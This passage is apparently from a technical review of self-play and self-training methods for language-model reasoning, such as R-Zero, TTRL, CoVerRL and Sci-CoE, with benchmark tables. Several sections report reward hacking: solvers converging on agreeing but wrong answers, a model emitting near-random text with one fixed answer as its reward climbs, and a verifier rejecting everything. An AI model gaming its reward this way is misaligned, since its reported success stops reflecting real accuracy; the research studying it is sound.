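After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1%. The first round alone raised it to 48.1%. With an untrained proposer, the score reached only 44.4%, so training the proposer mattered much more here than in Absolute Zero.

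Meanwhile, the pseudo-labels got worse. Huang, Yu and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and compared the pseudo-labels with answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model:

| Round | Pseudo-labels that matched GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 63% |

GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so these figures are approximate. The questions also got harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

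The proposer's reward makes this problem worse because it is highest when the solver's answers split evenly, which is also when the most common answer is least trustworthy. In Absolute Zero, harder problems don't make the reference answers less reliable, because Python runs a difficult program as reliably as an easy one.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* uses a vote among four answers for arithmetic and algebra problems, and the proposer earns a reward of 1 unless the four answers are all the same or all different. For programming problems, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the share of tests that its program passes. The proposer earns 1 if the program passes some but not all of the tests.

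The programming rule was meant to reward difficult problems, but it also rewards mistakes in the tests. If the solver writes a correct program and all five tests are correct, the proposer earns nothing, but if one test is wrong, the same program passes only four and the proposer earns 1.

The table shows the percent accuracy of three-billion-parameter models, averaged over three training runs. In the third column, the solver earned its reward just for putting the answer in the required format.

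| Task | Before training | Reward for format only | Untrained proposer | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 55.3 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| Programming (Codeforces) | 32.0 | – | 34.3 | 39.1 |

The model learned much more than formatting from the vote in multiplication, but for linear equations, formatting accounts for about 11 of the 16 points gained. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best test score a run reached at any point during training.

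One of the paper's examples shows how a vote can go wrong. The proposer asked for $384 \div (52 \times 2) + 7^3 - 111$. The solver worked out that the division gives about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235, although the true value is about 235.69. If most samples drop the fraction, the wrong answer wins the vote and is rewarded.

### Opponents and planted bugs

*SAGE* (Self-play Adversarial Games for Enhancement) requires the proposer to predict the answer to its own problem, and rewards it only if its prediction is right and the solver fails. An impossible problem therefore earns nothing, because the proposer can't answer it either. An interpreter checks the answers in the programming version, and an outside language model checks them in the mathematics version.

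Models with one to four billion parameters gained up to 10% on the MATH benchmark and 8% on MBPP, and training on either mathematics or code improved performance on the other. When the researchers removed the opponent but kept the interpreter's checks, the improvement shrank by 40% to 70%. Reliable checking therefore accounted for only part of the gain, and the choice of problems for much of the rest. Removing the opponent had a larger effect than leaving Absolute Zero's proposer untrained, but it is also a bigger change.

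Another system, also called *SAGE* (2026), uses one model to set tasks, plan solutions, write final answers and criticize the results. It starts from a small set of problems that a program can check, and filters new tasks to keep their quality from declining.

Self-play SWE-RL, from December 2025, applies the idea to software repair. One model plants bugs in existing software projects and learns to fix them, and tests show whether a repair works. Because people wrote these projects for many different purposes, the model doesn't have to invent all the variety itself.

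### How self-written problems become alike

When one kind of problem earns a high reward, training encourages the proposer to keep writing it. R-Zero's repetition penalty is meant to prevent this, but it compares only the wording of questions within a single batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty fell during training while the questions became more repetitive, which they call the "diversity illusion". The proposer returned to types of question from earlier rounds and reused others with a different story. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can become one about cars and wheels that takes the same steps to solve.

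To discourage the proposer from repeating a problem with a new story, Li, He and colleagues had a coding model turn each question into a short program with neutral variable names, which changes little when only the story changes. They then penalized the proposer for questions whose programs resembled those of other questions in the same round or in a stored record of past ones. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base trained this way scored 50.7% in mathematics, compared with 49.1% when trained with R-Zero. It reached 52.6% after five rounds, whereas models trained with R-Zero usually stopped improving or got worse after three.

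Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions* and found a much larger decline. The solver's mathematics score peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 34.6% by the tenth, well below its score of 46.2% before training. They used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, to examine samples of the questions.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New questions that were valid | 76.5% | 39.5% |
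| Training questions that belonged to the five commonest types | 17.0% | 69.0% |

An invalid question might leave out a necessary condition or contradict itself. R-Zero's filter made this problem worse, since only 27.6% of the questions it kept in round five were valid. A question with a missing condition is likely to get a mixture of answers, which the filter treats as a sign of useful difficulty. Li, Huang and colleagues found that by the tenth round, the vote was right on only 2% of questions, even among valid ones.

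To test whether the invalid questions did harm, they trained two solvers on 1,273 questions each. Both sets included the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other. The solver trained on the repaired questions finished at 49.9%, and the other at 46.5%.

Their own system, R-Quest, therefore trains the solver to reject invalid questions and reduces the proposer's reward when most of the solver's responses reject a question. To limit repetition, a frozen copy of the base model compares each new question with eight others, and the proposer gets no reward if any of the eight is the same type. If 10% of the questions are of that type, a new one has about a 43% chance of passing. If 30% are, the chance falls to about 6%.

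R-Quest scored 51.9% after ten rounds, its best result. The score eventually collapsed without the validity check, but without the repetition check it declined only slightly and stayed above the starting level. Invalid questions therefore seem to have hurt the score more than repeated ones. Comparing each question with 16 others made the questions more varied but lowered the scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar problems. R-Quest still relied on another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to label the examples that first taught the solver to recognize invalid questions.

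Another way to keep problems varied is to give the model something new to read before it writes each one. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write small interactive programs, such as puzzles and games, and to solve them. Before writing each program, the model read a document from a large collection of web pages and textbooks. Variety was scored on samples of 100 programs, where a score of 100 means that all of them are effectively different. Programs written from documents scored 68, and those written without them scored 4. At one point, the model without documents wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

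SPADE also uses hints to test difficulty. The proposer writes a hint for each program, and part of its reward is the difference between the solver's scores with and without the hint. This difference is small if the task is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if the task is easy, because the solver doesn't need it. The proposer earns the rest of its reward for programs that the solver succeeds at about half the time.

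The table shows the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and reasoning.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without documents | 53.5 |
| Without a record of past programs | 53.2 |
| Without that record or any training of the proposer | 40.5 |
| Fixed set of programs written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

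The version that scored 40.5% still read documents, and its programs were as varied as those of the full system, so variety alone was not enough. Because this version lacked two components, the result doesn't show which mattered more. The fixed set from GPT-5.5 also differs from the full system in several ways, including which model wrote the programs.

### Checking the problem and checking the answer

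Li, He and colleagues compared R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same base models and found that R-Zero scored higher in mathematics, even though Absolute Zero checks answers more reliably. R-Zero scored 49.1% and Absolute Zero 46.4% with four billion parameters, and the scores were 54.7% and 52.7% with eight billion. The comparison does not isolate the effect of how answers are checked, because R-Zero practises on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on Python programs. R-Zero also trains two networks instead of one.

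In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and separately varied which problems were accepted and how the solver was rewarded. A proposer wrote Python programs with inputs, and a solver predicted the outputs. In some runs, the interpreter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, while in others the system accepted any program it could read. The solver's reward came either from the interpreter or from a vote among 16 answers. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tiny programming language of 15 operations, in which every output is a single, unambiguous whole number.

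The table shows accuracy in percent. Where there is a range, it covers two ways of rewarding the proposer.

| Interpreter filters problems | Source of the solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14 | 53 |
| Yes | Interpreter | 71 | 61 |
| Yes | Vote | 67 | 60–63 |
| No | Interpreter | under 1 | 50–58 |
| No | Vote | under 1 | 18–38 |

With filtered problems, the vote worked almost as well as the interpreter. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed, even when the interpreter graded the answers, because the proposer began writing programs whose output could change between runs, and the solver could learn little from the "correct" answer. Programs in the tiny language always gave the same output, and solvers graded by the interpreter stayed close to their starting accuracy. Those graded by vote still got much worse. They learned to produce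 answers that agreed, which earns the full reward even if the shared answer is wrong. Once all the answers to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so GRPO has no signal for correcting them.

Pu and colleagues also found that when the solver learned from a vote on unfiltered problems, it collapsed into a false consensus sooner if the proposer was rewarded according to the interpreter's true outputs than if the proposer had no access to them. They suggest that a proposer with access writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers agree more easily.

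Small errors in the filter did damage before test scores fell. When the solver's reward was based on a vote, admitting 5% of the programs that should have failed raised the gap between its reward and its true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new problems of the same kind held up until the filter admitted a much larger share of these programs, and scores on a broader set of benchmarks held up even longer.

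Success still depends on what does the checking, but in these experiments checking the problems mattered more than checking the answers. An interpreter can check both whether a problem has a definite answer and whether the solver found it. Voting on answers succeeded in Pu and colleagues' study, but it still relied on an outside checker, because Python had already removed the bad problems. R-Zero has no such filter for questions in ordinary language, which helps explain why its scores fell as invalid questions accumulated and why R-Quest's validity check prevented the decline.

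## Experiments in mathematics with no outside checker

In R-Zero, the model supplied both the questions and the answer key, so either could have caused its decline. Other experiments use mathematics problems that people wrote and withhold only the answers. Most of these questions are sound, so it is easier to see what happens when a model judges its own answers.

### Training on a majority vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on benchmark questions without giving them the answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the models practise on the test questions themselves. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one serves as the pseudo-label, as in R-Zero. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64. The vote is repeated each time a question comes up, so the pseudo-labels can improve along with the model.

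The table shows accuracy in percent before and after this training. AMC is another American school competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
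| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 |

Each model was tested on the same questions it had practised on, so these are not ordinary test scores. But training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on one benchmark also raised its accuracy on the others, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose almost as high as when the rewards came from the true answers.

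Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. If mathematical ability had been the limit, the model should have done best on the easiest problems. Training on those problems alone raised accuracy on them to 71.2% and cut the average response from 2,339 tokens to 624. The low starting scores may also partly reflect how Zuo and colleagues ran the model. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 65.0% for the same untrained model on MATH problems, about twice the starting score in the table.

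Training on votes can take a model beyond the accuracy of its original majority answers. On AMC, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers scored more than 20 points higher than the untrained model's majority answers. As the model improved, it produced better votes, which gave better rewards.

The method's success on AIME is harder to explain, because the 7-billion-parameter model's votes were right on only 37% of questions at first. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were nevertheless accurate. They call this a "lucky hit": the model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the vote picked a wrong one, most of the others didn't match it and correctly earned no reward.

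The 92% overstates how much the rewards help, because rewards can be mostly accurate and still favor wrong answers. Suppose that 10 of the 64 answers agree on a wrong value, 6 are right, and the other 48 are scattered over different wrong values. The 48 correctly earn 0, so 75% of the rewards are accurate. But only wrong answers earn a reward, so training makes the right answer less probable. The index $J = T-F$ from the theory of unreliable checks is −0.17 on this question, because no right answer earns a reward ($T = 0$) and 10 of the 58 wrong ones do ($F = 0.17$). When the vote is right, every right answer earns a reward and no wrong one does, so $J$ is 1. If 37% of the votes are right and the others resemble this example, $J$ averages about 0.26. Lucky hits therefore limit the harm from wrong votes, but the improvement has to come from the questions on which the vote is right.

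When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. They conclude that the method fails when a model has too little prior knowledge of the task. Some runs on AIME also failed because of an unsuitable batch size or sampling temperature (the setting that controls how varied the answers are).

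### When the training continues

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward on larger sets of problems and tested the model on different ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 12,000 MATH problems, 919 past AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems. Accuracy on recent AIME and AMC problems roughly doubled each time. For the MATH and AIME sets, peak accuracy was as high as when they trained with the true answers.

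On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then fell sharply, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the full reward, as the false consensus did in the experiments of Pu and colleagues. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the problems led to a similar collapse.

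Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, which Zuo and colleagues had also used. They suggest that with so few questions, the model soon settles on one answer to each, after which training has no further effect. With a large set, the model keeps encountering questions on which its answers still differ, and it can easily raise the reward on all of them by giving the same answer to every question.

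They tried several ways to prevent the collapse:

- Setting aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with true answers was enough to find a good stopping point, since accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set.
- Taking all the votes once, from the untrained model, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. Updating the votes during training may therefore add little on a large set of problems.
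- Training only on the third of the problems with the strongest agreement prevented the collapse for three full passes. Accuracy reached about the level of training on all of DAPO with true answers.

The last method needs no labels, because strong agreement is itself a sign that a problem is easy for the model.

EasyRL, built by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, also moves from easy problems to hard ones, but it first trains on 2,000 easy problems with correct answers provided. It then works through 18,000 harder problems without them. If all the model's answers to a problem agree, the shared answer becomes the pseudo-label. If they almost agree (roughly nine in ten matching, when there are only two distinct answers), the model reviews the candidates and chooses one. The system sets the remaining problems aside for a later round, when a better model's answers may agree.

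The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.6 | 37.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.5 | 45.3 | 50.6 |

For comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers brought the two models to 35.7% and 43.3%. After the third round, further self-training brought "marginal or negative gains", according to a survey of self-play by Yu and colleagues, who attribute this to errors accumulating in the pseudo-labels. Their explanation is plausible because the problems that remain after each round are those on which the model's answers disagree most.

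### A verifier that can overrule the vote

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, call confident agreement on wrong answers the "consensus trap". When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with TTRL on the MATH training problems, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 95% to about 80% as the model's answers became more alike. The vote stayed right on only about 70% of questions. In their own system, CoVerRL, the same model also acts as a verifier:

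1. The solver writes 32 answers to a question, and the most common one becomes a provisional pseudo-label.
2. The verifier reads up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer and judges each one right or wrong. The system drops the question unless more than half of these verdicts are favourable.
3. The verifier also judges a solution that reached the least common answer, giving as many verdicts as in the previous step.
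4. Whenever a verdict is "wrong", the solver reads the criticism and writes six revised solutions.
5. Answers and revisions earn a reward for matching the pseudo-label. Verdicts earn one for accepting the most common answer or rejecting the least common.

The training uses no answer key. The vote trains the verifier and the verifier filters the vote, but the verifier has more information because it reads the whole solution as well as the final answer. If the vote is right on most questions, the verifier can learn to recognise sound reasoning and then reject a popular answer that rests on bad reasoning. The vote can't teach it to reject a mistake that wins wherever it occurs, because solutions with that mistake are always labelled correct.

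The table shows average accuracy in percent on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

The paper's main reported gain over TTRL, 4.7 to 5.9 points, is measured after the model has had a chance to check and revise its answers. The gain on first answers is 2.7 to 3.8 points. Revision did not help the models trained with TTRL, whose judgments of their own answers were too unreliable to guide it.

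The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on its own MATH-500 answers rose from 55.8% to 81.2%. This overstates how much the verifier improved, because the answers improved too. A verifier that accepted everything would have scored 53.5% before training and 69.0% afterwards, so the model's lead over it grew from about 2 points to 12. During training, the share of wrong answers it rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of right ones, which raised $J$ from about 0.17 to 0.45. About half of the wrong answers still passed, but the vote was right on about 88% of the questions that remained, up from 75% early in training.

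Filtering helped only when the verifier was also being trained. With an untrained verifier, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 33.4% on first answers, hardly better than TTRL. With a trained verifier but no filtering, it averaged 34.6%. Pan and colleagues also tried dropping the questions on which the model's answers agreed least, without using a verifier. This improved the pseudo-labels at first, but the benefit disappeared as the model's answers came to agree on nearly every question.

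The verifier could also fail. When Pan and colleagues combined the vote with an existing method that did not balance the two kinds of verdict, the verifier learned to reject almost every solution, right or wrong. This is as uninformative as accepting every solution, and the solver's accuracy collapsed too. In another run, they removed the reasoning that the model writes before its verdict. Within 100 steps, the verdicts shrank to bare statements such as "The answer is correct" and became much less accurate.

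CoVerRL's training lasted two passes through the MATH problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse on MATH only after more than two passes, so it is unclear whether CoVerRL would prevent such a collapse or merely delay it.

### Verifiers trained on true labels

When correct answers are available, researchers can use them to train the verifier directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for judging its own solutions correctly. At each step, the model answered a batch of DAPO problems, and a program labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The model then judged a sample containing equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and earned a reward when its verdict matched the label.

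This improved solving about as much as training on solving did. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and average tokens per solution. In the alternating version, training switched between solving and checking.

| Parameters in Qwen2.5 | Trained to solve | Trained to check | Alternating | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
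| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The two kinds of training differed more on some individual tests than they did on average. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 18.1% of the 2025 AIME problems when trained to solve and 11.7% when trained to check, but on the 2024 AIME, training to check gave the higher score. Training to check also made the solutions much shorter, which Chen and colleagues attribute to models noticing their errors sooner. As evidence, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the model trained to check recovered from them more often than the one trained to solve. Practice at checking may also help with solving for a simpler reason, which is that judging a solution usually requires working through the mathematics, so a reward for accurate verdicts also favours sound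 mathematical reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also argue that training a model to solve problems doesn't teach it to check solutions, even though training it to check helps it solve. Their evidence for this is weaker for the largest model they tested. When the models judged solutions written by another model, training to solve raised accuracy by 0.4 points for one of the two smaller models and lowered it by 4.6 for the other. But it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to check.

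This method needs the same answer key as ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, because every reward for a verdict depends on a reference answer.

*RL Tango* (2025), by Zha, Gao and colleagues, alternates between training a solver and training a separate verifier. The verifier assesses each step of a solution, which gives the solver more detailed feedback than a score for the final answer alone. The individual steps don't need labels because the verifier is rewarded when its overall verdict agrees with the reference answer. The method therefore still relies on reference answers to train the verifier, and it also uses them in the solver's reward.

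Neither method would work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek had mathematical experts grade model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to describe the faults in a proof and predict its grade. A verifier could predict the right grade while inventing the faults, so another check assessed whether the faults were real. The verifier's grades then supplied most of the solver's reward. The solver also graded its own proofs and received more reward when those grades were accurate. Later in training, repeated automatic checks replaced the experts in grading new proofs. Using a lot of computation on each problem, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The experts' grades, which are the true labels here, cost far more than an answer key, but DeepSeek needed them mainly to start the process.

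### How close self-checking comes to true answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, a Google-led study by Qi, Baby and colleagues, measures what a model loses by relying on its own judgment of its answers. The researchers used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had lied, which is impossible. Bob must therefore be a knave, so Ann told the truth and is a knight. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, which a program can check, and each extra person doubles the number of possible ways to label everyone as a knight or knave.

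In the basic method, a Gemma 3 model writes eight answers to each puzzle and judges each answer 16 times. An answer becomes a good example if the model judges it right at least 60% of the time, or a bad example if it judges it wrong at least 60% of the time. The system discards all other answers. DPO then trains the model to prefer the good examples to the bad ones. For oracle supervision, the researchers replaced the model's verdicts with the true solutions and left everything else the same.

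They compared this with three more elaborate methods. In the first, the revision method, the model criticizes and rewrites its answers over several turns, and an answer it rejected is paired with the revision it accepted. The second repeats the basic method for three rounds. The third trains the model on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five. The table shows the percentage of puzzles the 4-billion-parameter model solved completely.

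| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Self-checking, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Self-checking with revision | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Self-checking, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Self-checking, easy then harder puzzles | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| Oracle, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
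| Oracle, easy then harder puzzles | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

The oracle model, which had the true solutions, scored 46.6% after one stage of training and 53.3% after two. The study's main comparison measures all the self-checking results against the two-stage score, which gives gaps of roughly 8 to 13 points. Against the one-stage score, which is the fair comparison for a single round, basic self-checking trails by 5.9 points and self-checking with revision by 4.4. The two-stage self-checking method trails the two-stage oracle score by 8.5 points. The gap therefore widened with more training, because the oracle model gained more from the second stage.

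True solutions were most useful late in training. A model that checked itself on the easy puzzles and used true solutions only for the harder ones also reached 53.3%. A model that used true solutions first and checked itself later reached at most 48.0%. These results suggest saving scarce labels for the harder problems, the opposite of EasyRL's approach.

The other models gave very different results:

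| Model | Untrained | Best self-checking, one round | With revision | Oracle, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

The study's best result for self-checking came from the 12-billion-parameter model, which scored within a point of the oracle with revision. However, training on the true solutions added only 6.1 points for this model, compared with 15.6 for the 4-billion-parameter one, so there was less improvement to match. The table also has no result for two-stage oracle training of the larger model, and that training widened the gap at the smaller size. Size alone doesn't decide the outcome, since Qwen, with 7 billion parameters, achieved only about 16% of the oracle's improvement, while the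 4-billion-parameter Gemma achieved 72% with revision.

The verdicts help explain why the smallest model barely changed. The researchers had the two smaller Gemma models judge 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.02 and its verdicts carried almost no information. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 right answers and 21 wrong ones, for a $J$ of only 0.10. But after one round of training it accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which raised its $J$ to 0.44.

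A model can also spoil a right answer when it revises. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one round of revision by the 4-billion-parameter model corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones. The 1-billion-parameter model spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, so revision helped it little.

Self-checking mostly made the models more consistent at puzzles they could already solve occasionally, as the sharpening theory predicts. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

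The gains were much smaller when Qi and colleagues trained on OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning prompts that includes proofs and science questions with no automatic check. The table shows accuracy in percent. MATH-Hard contains the hardest MATH problems, and TabMWP has word problems based on tables.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | TabMWP | Knights and knaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
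| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 89.2 → 89.0 | 75.8 → 77.4 | 53.7 → 55.1 | 84.5 → 87.4 | 31.0 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 90.2 → 90.6 | 73.5 → 76.0 | 49.7 → 51.5 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 18.1 → 17.6 |

Doubling the training data for Gemma from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of answers brought little further improvement, and accuracy on TabMWP and the puzzles fell slightly.

Qi and colleagues suspect that the models could not tell good reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning on open-ended questions. They note that they can't confirm this. Without known answers to the prompts, they can't separate errors in the verdicts from the effect of training on one kind of question and testing on another. The gains may also have been small because the models had already practised similar mathematics before these experiments, and because scores near 90% leave little room to improve. The results are therefore only weak evidence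 that self-checking works poorly on open-ended questions.

### What short answers make possible

To count votes, a program must be able to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy in competition mathematics because the answers are short, and differently worded solutions can still reach the same one. Short answers also make grading less work, since one reference number is enough to mark every solution to a problem, however long, whereas DeepSeek's experts had to read each proof.

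Numerical answers also have so many possible values that independent mistakes rarely coincide. Mistakes coincide more often on multiple-choice questions. If 30% of a model's answers to a four-option question are right and 40% choose the same wrong option, the vote rewards 40 of every 70 wrong answers and none of the right ones. $J$ is then −0.57, much worse than in the example with scattered wrong answers. This may be one reason why TTRL did little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, where accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although the model may also have lacked the scientific knowledge.

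When a question has several right answers, a majority vote penalizes every right answer except the most common one. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses such questions, but notes that most methods based on TTRL still rely on how often an answer appears.

A model that checks its own answers also can't detect some of its errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. First, a small sample may not reflect the model's most common answer. Taking more samples reduces this error, and a training method that accounted for it matched or beat the best existing alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons. Second, the model's most common answer may itself be wrong. More samples don't help in that case, and Wang and colleagues conclude that identifying the error generally requires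 outside supervision. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs on DAPO, the reward rose just as accuracy collapsed, and the failure was visible only on problems with known answers.

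## Experiments on science examination questions

Science questions make self-checking harder, because a program often can't tell whether two answers agree. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Verifier*, point to the variety of answer formats and the many ways of writing the same result. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sorted about a million questions from public science collections. For 461,000 of them, fixed rules could check the answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, but the other 545,000 had answers that such rules couldn't check. Even when a program can compare answers, voting fails if most of a model's answers share a mistake. In *SCI-PRM* (2026), a model trained to judge scientific reasoning picked better answers than a majority vote among eight answers in every domain tested.

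*Sci-CoE* describes an attempt to apply solver-verifier self-play to science examination questions. The verifier writes verification strategies in ordinary language, and another language model applies them.

### From labelled to unlabelled questions

For each question, one model writes $N$ solutions and, with a different prompt, $M$ verification strategies. A strategy might be to check the units, test the physical properties a solution assumes, or repeat the calculation backwards. A much larger model with fixed weights, Qwen3-235B-A22B, then reads each solution with each strategy and decides whether the solution passes. The verdicts form a table in which $E_{ij}$ is 1 if solution $i$ passes strategy $j$ and 0 if it fails. This is the same pass-fail table that CURE uses, except that a model replaces the interpreter as the judge.

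Training begins with 4,000 questions that have reference answers, a quarter each from physics, biology, chemistry and mathematics. A solution earns 1 if it agrees with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The reward for a strategy depends on $R_j$, the share of wrong solutions that fail it:

$$r_j = \begin{cases} R_j & \text{if every right solution passes strategy } j\\ -R_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

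The second stage uses 18,000 or 30,000 questions without their answers. These also cover medicine, economics and computer science, and the larger set includes some law. A solution now earns the share of strategies that it passes:

$$r_i^{\text{sol}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} E_{ij}$$

Solutions that pass at least 80% of the strategies count as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The formula from the first stage then gives each strategy a consistency score, $r_j^{\text{con}}$.

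Two more scores depend only on the wording of the strategies. An embedding model turns each strategy into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Let $d_j$ be the distance of strategy $j$ from the average of all $M$ points. The "reliability" score is highest for strategies near that average:

$$r_j^{\text{rel}} = 1 - \frac{d_j}{\max_\ell d_\ell}$$

(The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) For the diversity score, the system flattens the points onto a plane and measures the direction $\theta_j$ of each one from the centre. Strategies that point in different directions from the others earn more:

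$$r_j^{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}\big(1-\cos(\theta_j-\theta_{j'})\big)$$

The full reward for a strategy is $r_j^{\text{con}} + 0.5\,r_j^{\text{rel}} + 0.5\,r_j^{\text{div}}$.

### Six plates or seven

One question in the paper involves the number of theoretical plates in a distillation column, which separates a mixture of liquids by repeatedly vaporizing and condensing it on a stack of plates. Theoretical plates are ideal plates on which liquid and vapour reach equilibrium. A candidate solution gives six, but the reference answer is seven.

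The judge passed the solution when its strategy was to check the steps broadly, because it found the material balances, the operating data and a rough estimate of the stages plausible. Under another strategy, which was to check the physical properties, it worked through the column stage by stage, found that six plates were too few, and failed the same solution.

The researchers present this disagreement as the reason to use varied strategies, and it shows that a specific instruction can reveal an error that a general one misses. But the second-stage reward depends on how many strategies of each kind the model writes. If 13 of 16 strategies resemble the broad check and three resemble the careful one, the wrong solution passes 81% of them and counts as right. The three strategies that caught the error then get a negative consistency score, which falls further as they reject more of the other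 wrong solutions.

### Rewards that favour undemanding checks

The formula for the first stage has a similar fault even when the reference answers are known. The table applies the formula to a question with four right and four wrong solutions. For comparison, the table also gives the reward under CURE's rule divided by the number of wrong solutions, and the index $J$, which is the acceptance rate for right solutions minus the rate for wrong ones.

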